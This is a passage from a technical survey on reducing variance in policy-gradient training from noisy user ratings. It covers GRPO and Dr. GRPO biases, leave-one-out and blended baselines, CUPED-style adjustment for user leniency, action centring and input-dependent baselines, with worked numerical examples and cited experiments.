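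With right-or-wrong scores, σ is small when most answers in the group get the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group split seven to one. Its standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Dividing by σ therefore multiplies advantages by 3 in the seven-to-one group and by 2 in the evenly split group. As a result, requests that the model almost always or almost never gets right gain weight relative to those it gets right half the time.

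Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, and they also found a length bias in GRPO. GRPO divides each answer's update by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and the model can learn to make its wrong answers longer. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions.

They compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, without a loss of accuracy. But because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, the comparison does not show how much harm the division by σ does on its own. *Shrinking the Variance* cites later work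 in which dividing by σ did not improve performance.

Sources disagree on whether dividing by σ at least makes training steadier. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, say it lowers the variance of the gradient, while the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a small σ can make gradients unstable. Another argument for dividing ratings by σ is that some users spread their ratings over the whole scale and others stay near the middle. But Koren gained little by modelling such differences, and four ratings are too few to measure a user's habits, because their spread mostly reflects noise and how much these particular answers differed. A spread estimated from many of the user's past ratings would be safer.

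Discarding unanimous groups also distorts the advantages. These groups contribute nothing to the update, so some methods keep sampling until the scores differ. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, in the remaining groups, correct answers get too little credit on hard questions and too much on sufficiently easy ones, and that dividing by σ does not remove the bias. For example, with two answers per question, every remaining group has one right and one wrong answer, so the right one is always 0.5 above the group mean. Its true advantage is 0.9 if the model solves the question 10% of the time, and 0.1 if the model solves it 90% of the time.

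### When each user rates only one answer

Live users rarely rate four answers to one request, and usually see one answer and rate it once, if at all. A system could still group ratings from different users who made the same request, but then leniency would no longer cancel. Subtracting the mean of three other users' ratings leaves the user's own leniency in place, with a variance of 1, and adds the average leniency of the other three, with a variance of 1/3, so the variance due to leniency rises from 1 to 1.33.

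| Who rates the four answers | What the system subtracts | Variance of the gradient estimate from four ratings | Ratings for a standard error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one user, in one sitting | mean of the other three ratings | 0.0225 | 144 |
| four users | exact state value, 3.2 + X | 0.0313 | 200 |
| four users | overall average, 3.2 | 0.0938 | 600 |
| four users | mean of the other three ratings | 0.1267 | 811 |

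With four different users, the leave-one-out baseline needs about 35% more ratings than the overall average, which is much simpler.

The table assumes that all requests are alike. If some requests are hard and tend to draw low ratings, the mean rating of the other answers also reflects that difficulty. In the example, ratings of answers to the same request have a variance of 1.54, so the mean of three ratings has an error variance of 0.51. This mean is a better baseline than the overall average only if the variance of average ratings across requests is greater than 0.51.

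*Shrinking the Variance* blends the two averages:

b = (1 − λ) · (mean of the other answers to this request) + λ · (mean over the other requests),

λ = ((n − 1) / n) · v / (s + v).

Here n is the number of requests in the batch, v is the error variance of the first mean, and s is the variance of the true average score across requests. The system estimates v and s from the other requests in the batch, so the gradient stays unbiased.

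If s and v are both 0.51 and the batch is large, λ is close to one half. The average squared difference between a rating and its baseline is then 1.80, compared with 2.05 for either mean alone. If all requests are alike, λ approaches 1 and the baseline becomes the overall average.

On tasks with checkable answers, the blended baseline reduced gradient variance by 11.2% to 67.1% relative to RLOO, depending on the experiment. On grade-school maths, a small model reached 55.2% accuracy with two answers per question, 57.3% with four and 58.9% with eight, averaged over five runs. These accuracies were 0.4 to 0.9 points above the best alternative. The gains are modest, but the extra computation is negligible. The method should help more with ratings from different users, because the mean of a few such ratings is very noisy.

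The optimal baseline from the previous section also has a group version. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* as using a length-weighted average of the group's rewards. This matches the formula for b* if the squared norm of the score function's gradient vector grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If the four-star answer in the group 4, 3, 3, 2 is twice as long as each of the others, the baseline is 3.2 instead of the plain average of 3.

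Xu and Ding's own method drops the group, which brings it closer to the situation with live users. The model answers each question once per update, and the baseline is a running estimate of its success rate on that question:

new estimate = old estimate + η · (score − old estimate).

The system subtracts the old estimate rather than the updated one to avoid bias. The step size η is larger when the policy has changed a lot since it last answered the question, so old scores lose weight faster. The starting value comes from the initial model's eight answers to each question.

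They trained Qwen3-8B, with access to a Python interpreter, on maths problems with checkable answers. Across five competition benchmarks, the majority vote among 32 answers was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% after GRPO. The average accuracy of a single answer was 56.0%, compared with 55.7% after GRPO, so the individual answers that a user would see were hardly better.

The efficiency gains from dropping groups are clearer. During GRPO training, the share of answers in unanimous groups, which taught the model nothing, rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. GRPO also has to wait for the slowest answer in each group. In a simulation of agents whose tasks vary greatly in length, collecting 24 answers took 486 seconds with groups and 112 without.

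The running estimate works because training repeats the same questions. Live users seldom repeat a request word for word, so a system that learns from their ratings would have to keep an estimate for each user or each type of request, as the next section describes.

### Scoring the whole group with a reward model

The usual solution to the shortage of ratings is a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to predict a score for any answer. It can score as many answers to one request as the system samples, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The same model scores every answer in a group, so differences between those scores can't come from one rater being more lenient than another. A later section covers simulated users, which are another way to get several ratings.

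In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested RLOO with reward models trained on human preferences. The data included 93,000 pairs of summaries and 112,000 pairs of assistant replies, each labeled with the preferred one. For the evaluation, GPT-4 instead of human judges compared each new answer with a reference answer.

| Method | Win rate on summaries (Pythia-6.9B) | Win rate on assistant replies (Llama-7B) |
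|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per request | 77.9% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with a running average of all rewards as baseline | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| PPO, which trains a value model | 67.6% | 32.0% |

The last figure for PPO (proximal policy optimization) probably reflects that particular run more than it reflects value models, since the run's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. The running average is a more useful comparison, although RLOO also benefited from more answers per request. Two answers worked nearly as well as four, with win rates averaging 61.3% and 61.9% respectively across three combinations of model and data.

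Ahmadian and colleagues also found that PPO did worse when they accepted more bias to reduce variance. They argue that variance is less of a concern when training starts from a capable language model. That may not hold for raw ratings, because a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas in the example 97% of the variance of a rating has nothing to do with the answer.

In a further test, they added random noise to the reward model's scores. RLOO lost less reward than RAFT, which trains only on the highest-scoring answer in each group. This noise resembles e in the example, not the leniency of a user who rates the whole group, which would have cancelled.

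The more recent work contains little evidence from human feedback. *Shrinking the Variance* includes one test with a reward model trained on 700,000 preference pairs. In that test, the win rate on a chat benchmark was 55.3% with RLOO and 56.7% with the paper's baseline. Liu and colleagues, and Xu and Ding, used only tasks with checkable answers. None of these experiments used star ratings from live users as training data.

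With a reward model, exogenous influences enter earlier, when the model is trained on the ratings. Pairwise comparisons give some protection that separate star ratings lack, because one annotator judges both answers and any leniency towards both cancels. Suppose length has no effect on the rating, but an earlier assistant gave long answers to 80% of lenient users and 20% of strict ones, perhaps because lenient users chat more. The average of X is then +0.6 among users who got long answers and −0.6 among the rest. A reward model without information about the user will predict ratings 1.2 stars higher for long answers, a difference three times the effect of the better answer.

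Subtracting the group mean cannot remove this error, because some answers in a group are longer than others. Collecting more ratings of the same kind cannot remove it either. If leniency were independent of which answer a user received, more ratings would be enough to average it out.

### Correcting for known error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues deal with rewards that are sometimes wrong, such as a score of 1 for an incorrect solution. Let r* be the true score, 0 or 1, and r the observed one. Write ρ₊ for the probability that a wrong answer scores 1, and ρ₋ for the probability that a right answer scores 0. The observed score then averages

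ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · r*,

and solving for r* gives the corrected score

r̂ = (r − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

which equals the true score on average.

AceMath-7B-RM, one of the reward models tested, accepted 2.0% of wrong maths answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The correction turns its 1s into 1.667 and its 0s into −0.034. The corrected score for a right answer averages 0.608 × 1.667 − 0.392 × 0.034 = 1.00, as it should.

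Subtracting the group mean cancels the ρ₊ in the correction's numerator, and dividing by σ cancels its denominator, so the correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. El Mansouri and colleagues point this out and either use the correction with Dr. GRPO or divide by an estimate of what σ would be without the errors.

They first corrupted the scores of grade-school maths answers at known rates. With ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.3, Qwen3-0.6B reached 65.9% accuracy under Dr. GRPO without the correction and 70.6% with it, compared with 74.3% on clean scores. They then used existing reward models and estimated the error rates from questions with known solutions. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B with AceMath-7B-RM, from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming tasks, the two language models gained 1.5 and 0.1 points.

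These gains may simply come from larger updates. The experiments used a single pair of error rates for all questions, so under Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, 1.70 for AceMath-7B-RM. Raising the learning rate by 70% and weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point by the same factor would have the same effect. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected noisy scores than with clean ones, 71.0% against 65.7%. The paper suggests that the correction acts as regularisation, but the run on clean scores had no multiplier, so larger updates could also explain the difference. A run on uncorrected scores with the same multiplier would show whether they do.

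σ varies between questions, so the version that re-estimates it does more than multiply by a constant. At the one noise setting reported for Qwen3-0.6B, this version raised accuracy from 75.7% to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% with clean scores.

Applying the method to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would require different error rates for different users, because a lenient user approves of many poor answers and rejects few good ones, while a strict user does the reverse. Estimating these rates requires answers whose quality is already known, and these are easy to get for arithmetic but much harder to get for advice. Even with the right rates, the correction amplifies noise when a user's ratings are close to random. For a user with ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.5, it multiplies every difference between ratings by 10, and so multiplies the variance of the ratings by 100.

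## Removing the effects of the user and the period

Some users rate many conversations. Someone who has given most answers two stars will probably be strict next time too, whichever answer the assistant chooses. Companies that run online experiments use such histories to make their comparisons more precise, and a training system can use the same arithmetic to compute a baseline for each user.

### A user's earlier ratings

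An online experiment assigns users at random to the old or the new version of a product and compares the groups' averages. By chance, one group may contain more lenient users than the other. Deng, Xu and colleagues proposed a correction for this in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*. They called it CUPED, for Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data:

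estimated effect = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − c · (C̄₁ − C̄₀).

Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the average ratings under the new and the old version. C̄₁ and C̄₀ are the same users' average ratings from before the experiment. The earlier rating C is a control variate, so the best coefficient c is again Cov(Y, C) / Var(C).

In the rated-answer example, two ratings by the same user share only the user's leniency X. Their covariance is 1 and each has a variance of 1.54, so c = 1 / 1.54 = 0.65. Suppose the users who received better answers had averaged 3.3 stars before the experiment and the others 3.1. CUPED then subtracts 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 from the measured difference.

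The correlation between two such ratings is also 0.65, so using one earlier rating removes 0.65² = 42% of the variance. The average of ten earlier ratings contains the same leniency but only a tenth of the other variance, so using it removes 62%. Knowing X exactly would remove at most 65%.

| What the system knows about the user | Best c | Share of the variance removed | Ratings of each answer for a standard error of 0.1 |
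|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 0% | 300 |
| one earlier rating | 0.65 | 42% | 170 |
| the average of ten earlier ratings | 0.95 | 62% | 110 |
| X exactly | 1 | 65% | 100 |

For training, the same coefficients give a baseline that works for any number n of earlier ratings:

b = 3.2 + n / (n + k) · (the user's average so far − 3.2).

Here k is the variance of everything else in a rating divided by the variance of leniency, or 0.54 in the example. A new user's baseline is the overall average, 3.2. It falls to 2.42 after one two-star rating, and is 2.06 after ten ratings that average two stars. Estimating the policy gradient with a standard error of 0.025 takes 600 conversations with the flat average as the baseline, 340 with one earlier rating per user, and 220 with ten.

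### Why the history must come first

CUPED leaves the expected effect unchanged because random assignment makes C̄₁ and C̄₀ equal on average. This holds only if the new version cannot change C. Suppose an analyst sets C to a second rating that the user gave during the experiment, after another answer of the same kind. This rating is also 0.4 stars higher for users who get better answers, and the best coefficient within each group is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. CUPED then subtracts 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.27 stars from the true effect of 0.4 and gives an estimate of 0.13. The variance still falls as expected, so the result looks like a precise estimate of a small effect.

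In training, the cut-off is the present action, so earlier ratings qualify even if they were given to the same assistant. A running average of these ratings can still absorb a lasting improvement in the assistant, as discussed in a later section.

### How much history predicts in practice

On Microsoft's search engine Bing, Deng and colleagues reduced variance by about 50%, so an experiment needed half the users or half the time. *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) reports that one week of earlier data was enough to reduce the variance of searches per user by more than 45%. A 50% reduction requires a correlation of 0.71 between past and present behaviour.

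Ratings seem to be much less predictable than that. In *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) predicted user feedback from each user's past average. This reduced the squared error, compared with predicting the overall average for everyone, by 13% on each of two sets of MovieLens film ratings, 6% on internal Netflix data and 2% on Amazon book reviews. The 11% from the Netflix Prize is in the same range.

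If leniency makes up 11% of the variance, k rises from 0.54 to about 8. Adjusting for one earlier rating from the same user then removes only 1% of the variance, and adjusting for ten removes 6%. Subtracting the last rating in full would increase the variance by 78%, whereas in the example it would have reduced the variance by 30%. A team should therefore estimate k from its own data before relying on user histories.

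Many users also have little history, as in the Alexa data. If they rate 5% of their sessions, like the users of the coding agents, they need about 200 sessions to give ten ratings. By then the earliest ratings may be out of date, because leniency drifts over time, as Koren found. If a user's leniency today correlates at 0.8 with their leniency at the time of the earlier rating, adjusting for that rating removes 27% of the variance in the example instead of 42%.

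A poor coefficient can increase the standard error even in very large experiments. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Booking, Statsig and Walmart estimate one coefficient from all users together. At ByteDance, this method more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments.

The problem arises when past ratings predict present ones differently in the two groups. Let c₁ and c₀ be the best coefficients in each group, and p₁ and p₀ the groups' shares of the users. In a large experiment, the coefficient fitted to all users together approaches p₁c₁ + p₀c₀, but p₀c₁ + p₁c₀ minimises the variance of the difference. The fitted coefficient gives more weight to the larger group, whereas the smaller group's coefficient should get more weight because that group contributes more of the variance. The variance-minimising baseline for two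 actions swaps its weights in the same way.

Suppose 10% of users get a new version whose ratings no longer depend on leniency, so c₁ = 0 and c₀ = 0.65. The common coefficient is 0.58, but the value that minimizes the variance of the estimated effect is 0.065. Using the common coefficient makes that variance 68% higher than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate coefficient for each group, which in large samples never gives a higher variance than no correction.

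### Effects of the hour or the day

User histories cannot remove the effect of the outage Z, because the outage is unrelated to who is rating. Earlier ratings by other users can help, because an outage that lasts an hour lowers everyone's ratings in that hour. Suppose Z is the same for all users within an hour. With the best coefficient, the average of ten ratings by other users from earlier in the hour removes 66% of the variance due to Z, and the average of 100 removes 95%. These ratings arrive before the agent acts, so a baseline can validly use them. This method doesn't help with the first ratings in each hour, since there are no earlier ones to average.

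Subtracting the average rating for each hour works best if the agent gives both kinds of answer in every hour. In a switchback experiment, everyone is switched between versions from one period to the next, so the average for an hour contains the entire effect of the version. Subtracting it would remove what the experiment is meant to measure.

A switchback is also far more sensitive to period effects than a test that runs both versions side by side. If 1,000 users rate per hour, the average rating for one hour has a variance of about 0.251, of which Z contributes 0.25. Estimating the difference between versions with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 50 hours of each version, and adding more users per hour barely reduces that. If both versions run side by side, Z cancels within the hour and 250 ratings of each are enough.

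In *CUPED on Steroids*, Pankratev and Arora (2026) extend CUPED to switchbacks by adding more covariates, with safeguards against those that leak information about the treatment. They argue that covariates which explain differences between periods help disproportionately, and their simulations show large gains in statistical power. They also derive an upper limit on what any such adjustment can achieve. In the example, that limit depends almost entirely on how well earlier data predict outages.

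### Centring the action

The background of a rating may be too complicated or change too fast to predict. Action centring removes it on average without a model. It comes from research on contextual bandits, problems in which an agent sees some information about the situation, chooses one action and receives one reward. Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, write the reward as

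R = g + A · f + noise.

The background g is the expected reward if the agent does nothing special (A = 0), and f is the effect of acting (A = 1). The background may depend on the situation in any way and may change abruptly. The agent acts with probability π and multiplies the reward by A − π.

1. With probability π the agent acts. The multiplier is 1 − π and the reward averages g + f, which contributes π(1 − π)(g + f).
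2. With probability 1 − π it does not act. The multiplier is −π and the reward averages g, which contributes −π(1 − π)g.
3. The two contributions add up to π(1 − π)f. The background has cancelled, and dividing by π(1 − π) gives an unbiased estimate of f.

In the example, π is 0.5 and f is 0.4, so the product R · (A − π) averages 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. This equals the policy gradient from earlier because the score of a logistic policy is A − π, which makes R · (A − π) the REINFORCE estimate without a baseline.

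Centring therefore removes the background's bias but leaves its variance, which a baseline can reduce. The two techniques combine well:

(A − π) · (R − ĝ),

where ĝ is any guess at the background made before the action. Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits*, trace this form to the econometrician Robinson. It is accurate if either the guess ĝ or the probability π is accurate. An agent that sets its own probabilities knows π exactly, so a bad guess costs only precision. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simply set ĝ to zero.

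### What happens without centring

Centring matters most when a system fits a model of how features of an action affect the reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an example in which ordinary regression estimates an effect with the wrong sign. In this example, each unit of a feature, which we can call "detail", raises the reward by 1. In even rounds the agent can choose a detail of 1 or 1/3, and the background is −1. In odd rounds both actions have a detail of 0, and the background is +1.

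Detail is correlated with low rewards in the data, so if the agent has tried both actions equally often, the regression estimates the effect of detail as −1 instead of +1. The agent then picks the less detailed action in every even round, and further data never change this choice.

Centring subtracts the average detail of the actions the agent might have chosen. In odd rounds this leaves zero, so those rounds don't affect the estimate. In even rounds the two actions become +1/3 and −1/3, with rewards of 0 and −2/3, so the estimated effect is +1. A chat assistant could have the same problem if users asked for detailed answers mainly during outages.

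### Two conditions and their price

The derivation assumes that the background does not depend on the present action and that the agent chooses at random. If π is 0 or 1, A − π is always zero and the estimate contains no information. Most standard algorithms for linear bandits choose deterministically given their past data, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that any such algorithm can fail completely. An adversary who can predict the choice lowers the background by 1 whenever the agent is about to choose the better action, so every reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing.

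Theorists measure a bandit algorithm by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. For the algorithm of Greenewald and colleagues, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions lead to only about ten times the regret. The bound depends on the number of features in the action effect, but not on the complexity of the background. When the background changes over time, the standard method in their comparison can have regret proportional to the number of decisions, which means that the agent keeps making the same mistakes.

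Their guarantee is easier to meet because it compares the agent only with policies that also keep randomising. In their tests, the probability of acting stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. In the ratings example, an agent that can give the better answer at most 80% of the time loses at least 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 stars per conversation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm, BOSE, drops this limit and randomises only among actions it has not yet ruled out. Its total loss relative to the best unrestricted policy still grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the best possible result for problems with no changing background.

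Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared BOSE with four other algorithms on simulated problems with two actions and ten features. Without a background term, BOSE's robustness was a disadvantage, and it did slightly worse than all the others. When they added a background, its performance hardly changed and it clearly beat the others. But they based that background on the one in their impossibility proof, so it was especially hard for the other algorithms. *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (2019) reports a further improvement for background rewards that change over time.

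### HeartSteps

Greenewald and colleagues developed action centring for mobile health and tested it on data from a pilot study of HeartSteps, an Android app that encourages people to walk. At five points each day, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 if the participant was available. The reward was log(0.5 + x), where x is the number of steps the participant took in the next 30 minutes.

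How much someone walks in a given half-hour depends on their job, the weather and many other things that a phone does not record. The effect of a message is probably simpler. Greenewald and colleagues let it depend on four features: the number of messages in the past week, two indicators of location, and how much the person's step count usually varies at that time of day. They treated yesterday's steps, recent activity and the temperature as affecting only the baseline step count, which the centred algorithm did not need to model.

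Estimates from 33,797 recorded time points suggest that action centring would have increased step counts by 3.9% over the study's fixed rule, which sent messages with probability 0.6. The standard method would have increased them by 1.6%. The fixed rule chose the messages that participants received, so neither algorithm was tested directly. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the reward uses a logarithm of the step count. Going from 0 to 10 steps raises the reward by 3.0, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by 0.7, so a 3.9% gain on this scale need not mean 3.9% more steps in total.

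A more serious limit is that action centring measures only a message's effect on the next half-hour. Greenewald and colleagues included the count of past messages because people get used to messages or tire of them, so today's message can change tomorrow's background. Action centring ignores that later effect. Similarly, an answer that leaves a user more patient in the next conversation gets no credit for that patience. A contextual bandit is suitable only if such delayed effects are small.

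### Replacing a rating with its predicted mean

Recommender systems face a related problem, because the same user may buy an item one day and ignore it the next. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Stabilization for Recommender Systems* (Cai, Bao and colleagues, 2023) trains a second model to predict the average reward for each state and action. The agent then learns from that prediction, r̂(s, a), instead of the observed reward.

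This removes noise but leaves the background, which a baseline would remove. In the example, a perfect prediction is r̂ = 3 + X + 0.4A. It excludes the outage Z and the noise e, but answers rated by a lenient user still score two stars higher than those rated by a strict user.

| What the policy gradient uses | Leniency removed | Outage and noise removed | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
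| the observed rating | no | no | 2.935 |
| the predicted rating | no | yes | 2.810 |
| the observed rating minus 3.2 + X | yes | no | 0.125 |
| the predicted rating minus 3.2 + X | yes | yes | 0 |

The zero in the last row makes the method look better than it is, because the prediction model has to learn the 0.4 from the same noisy ratings, and their noise causes errors in the model. The method helps if the model can learn from old ratings or from similar users and items.

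Errors in the prediction also do more harm than errors in a baseline. If the model has learned an effect of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the expected gradient is 0.025 instead of 0.1, and more conversations will not correct it unless the model improves. Adding the term (R − r̂) · ∇ log π would remove this bias, but the result is the corrected action-dependent baseline from earlier, which brings back the noise and a variance of 0.125.

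Cai and colleagues first tested their method on Virtual Taobao, a simulator of an online shop. The reward was 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, drawn at random using a known purchase probability. They counted the training episodes each method needed to reach a set performance level five times, averaged over ten runs. REINFORCE never reached that target with observed rewards but took 7,560 episodes with predicted ones. The count fell from 9,430 to 4,870 for URL, a stronger method, and from 2,070 to 1,620 for a method that learns action values. In these last two comparisons, the versions with predicted rewards also shared their representation of users and items with the prediction model, so predicted rewards may not explain the whole gain.

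They also ran a two-week live test of coupon recommendations with more than 10 million participants. Users of the new system came back 3.16% more often and made 0.89% more payments with coupons than a control group, whose system considered only the immediate reward. The new system both planned for long-term rewards and predicted them, so the test cannot separate their effects.

### When predicted rewards mislead

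Chidambaram and colleagues found that predicted rewards can also make recommendations much worse. They studied generative recommenders, which are trained to predict the next item a user will choose, much as a language model predicts the next word. They then tried to steer the trained models towards items that users rate highly.

Two of their methods, PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), relied on a reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred item in a pair, and here the reward model determined which item was preferred. The reward model predicted ratings poorly. On the smaller MovieLens set, its squared error was 1.22, compared with 0.92 for simply predicting each film's average rating.

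To measure quality, Chidambaram and colleagues checked how high each recommender ranked a held-out item that the user had rated at least 4.5. On the smaller MovieLens set, this ranking score fell by 77% after PPO and by 93% after DPO, but the reward model scored PPO's recommendations 16% higher than before. On the larger set, DPO lowered the ranking score by 89% and raised the reward model's score by 18%.

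The ranking score probably overstates how much the recommendations worsened, because the held-out items are ones that users found without the new recommender. Recommending a film that a user would have loved but never saw counts as a miss. Still, if a reward model predicts ratings less accurately than a film's average rating does, there is little reason to think the new recommendations were good.

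Cai and colleagues had better results partly because they used the reward model's predictions only for items the system had shown, where the predictions smooth out noise in the real feedback. PPO and DPO used its predictions for any item the recommender generated, including many with few ratings or none. An assistant trained on predicted ratings also risks learning from poor predictions when it starts to write answers unlike any that users have rated.

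### Exponential weights

Chidambaram and colleagues instead trained on observed ratings, giving each recorded choice a weight of exp(r / λ). A small λ makes high ratings count for much more than low ones, and a large λ keeps the recommender close to the recorded behaviour. The ideal result is the policy

π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(r(s, a) / λ),

where π₀ is the policy that produced the data and the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Adding b(s) to every reward in a state multiplies all its weights by the same factor, exp(b(s) / λ), which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. In the example with λ = 1, the probability of the better answer rises from 0.50 to 0.60 for lenient and strict users alike, without a baseline.

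All the weights are positive, which is an advantage when training on old data. Subtracting a baseline of 4.2 would turn a three-star rating into −1.2, and training would then make the recommender less likely to suggest that film. The lost probability would go to other films, most of which the user has never chosen and would probably like less. Chidambaram and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid weights that can be negative when the catalogue is large.

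The cancellation is exact only if the recommender can fit each state separately. A real network shares its parameters across users. If a lenient user gives a choice two more stars than a stricter user would, that choice gets 7.4 times the weight at λ = 1 and 55 times at λ = 0.5, so lenient users' tastes could dominate training. Subtracting each user's average rating before computing the weights would prevent this and keep every weight positive.

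Exponential weights also favor items with erratic ratings, because an unusually high rating gains more weight than an equally low one loses. At λ = 0.5, normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.25 raises an item's average weight as much as an extra quarter of a star would. Chidambaram and colleagues do prove a limit on how far noise can reduce recommendation quality, and the limit tightens as λ grows. Values of λ between about 0.5 and 1 worked best in their tests on three public datasets.

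Exponential weighting raised the ranking score by 12% on the smaller MovieLens set, 9% on the larger one and 9% on Amazon books, compared with the recommender before this training. Weighting each choice by the rating itself raised it by 10%, 5% and 6%. On the internal Netflix data, exponential weighting scored about twice as high as weighting by the rating. The public results suggest that most of the benefit comes from using observed ratings, and the exponential form adds a little more.

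## Baselines that use information from after the action

A baseline of 3.2 + X leaves a variance of 0.125 in the gradient estimate, and half of that comes from the outage Z. The policy has no information about the outage when it answers, but training usually runs hours or days later. By then the operator has a log of outages, which the baseline can use.

### When later information is allowed

Suppose the baseline b(s, z) depends on the state and on a later observation z. Among conversations that share both, the baseline is a fixed number, and the term it adds to the gradient averages, leaving out the minus sign,

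b(s, z) · Σₐ P(a | s, z) · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here P(a | s, z) is the share of these conversations in which the agent took action a. If z is independent of the action given the state, that share is π(a | s), and the sum is zero by the same proof as for state-dependent baselines. If z carries information about the action, the shares differ from the policy's probabilities and the sum is generally not zero.

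A baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased if it has the same average after every action in a given state, which is a weaker condition than independence from the action. In the rated-answer example, with both answers equally likely, the baseline lowers the expected gradient by a quarter of the difference between its average after a better answer and its average after a plain one.

The outage passes this test because it is equally common after both answers. With the baseline 3.2 + X + Z, the average of (R − b)² falls from 0.54 to 0.29, so the variance of the gradient estimate falls from 0.125 to 0.25 × 0.29 − 0.01 = 0.0625. The expected gradient is still 0.1. Reaching a standard error of 0.025 now takes 100 conversations instead of 200.

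A correlation between outages and answers is harmless if the state explains it. Suppose some users mention the outage in their question, and the assistant then gives plain answers more often. Outages and plain answers become correlated, but among conversations with the same question, the policy's random choice of answer is still independent of the outage.

Both the event and the variable that records it have to meet the condition. Server monitors record an outage whatever the assistant wrote. A log compiled from user complaints is riskier, because a better answer might explain how to report the fault. Random errors in the log only reduce precision. If the log is wrong 10% of the time regardless of the answer, the best baseline that uses it gives a variance of 0.085.

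If there is no log, other users' ratings from the same hour can be used instead. A baseline computed afterwards can include both earlier and later ratings, as long as this user's answer did not affect them.

### Input-driven environments

Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, worked out the theory for systems that depend on a stream of outside events, such as jobs arriving at a group of servers. They call this stream the input and define an input-driven environment by three rules:

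- The next state depends on the current state, the action and the current input: P(s′ | s, a, z).
- The next input depends only on earlier inputs: P(z′ | z₀, …, z).
- The reward depends on the state, the action and the input: r(s, a, z).

The action does not appear in the second rule, so the inputs are exogenous. Whether or not the agent observes the current input, the sequence of inputs from a given step on is independent of the action at that step, given what the agent observes. Mao and colleagues prove from this that a baseline can use the entire future input sequence without adding bias.

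They also derive the variance-minimising baseline. It is b* from earlier, computed separately for each input sequence, with Q(s, a) replaced by Q(ω, a, **z**), the expected return after action a if the agent observes ω and the inputs from that step on are **z**. In practice they used the simpler V(ω, **z**), the average of Q over the policy's actions.

Their smallest example is a walker on a line who chooses a step of +1 or −1 while the input adds a random push of +1 or −1. The reward is the sum of the step and the push. At the start of training, with a discount of 0.9, their formulas give a gradient variance of 12.5 with the ordinary value baseline and 5.6 with the input-dependent one. The remaining 5.6 comes from the walker's own later steps, which are as random as the pushes and which this baseline does not correct for. Stronger pushes would make the reduction larger.

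In a more realistic example, an agent assigns each arriving job to one of two servers. A burst of large jobs lowers the return no matter which server the agent picked for the previous job. Using the actual sequence of arrivals in the baseline cut the gradient variance by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in tests by 33%.

### Learning from repeated inputs

An input-dependent baseline is hard to learn because its argument is a long sequence. Mao and colleagues first tried a recurrent network that reads the sequence, but it did not significantly improve on a state-dependent baseline. They succeeded by running the agent several times on the same inputs, which is easy in a simulator.

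One version restricts training to ten fixed input sequences and trains a separate value network for each. The other trains a single network to adapt quickly to any new sequence. This network adapts on half of the runs with that sequence and supplies the baseline for the other half, and then the halves swap. The runs are split because a baseline adapted on a run's own return would contain information about that run's actions.

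They tested both versions on five simulated tasks with input sequences that the agents had not seen in training. Two were computer systems tasks, distributing jobs over ten servers and choosing the quality of a video stream as bandwidth fluctuates. On these, the reward was 25% to 33% higher than with a state-dependent baseline. The other three tasks involved robots, such as a walker in gusty wind, and the reward ranged from 25% higher to three times as high. The network that adapts to new sequences did best on the two systems tasks and eventually did best on the robot tasks.

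These experiments used small networks and the standard methods of 2018, so their measurements are now mainly of historical interest. The theorem still applies to ratings, but the training method transfers less well because nobody can replay a live user's afternoon with a different answer. However, a yes-or-no outage is much simpler than a sequence of 500 jobs. Its effect is a single number, which a regression can estimate from ordinary ratings.

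### The tone of the next message

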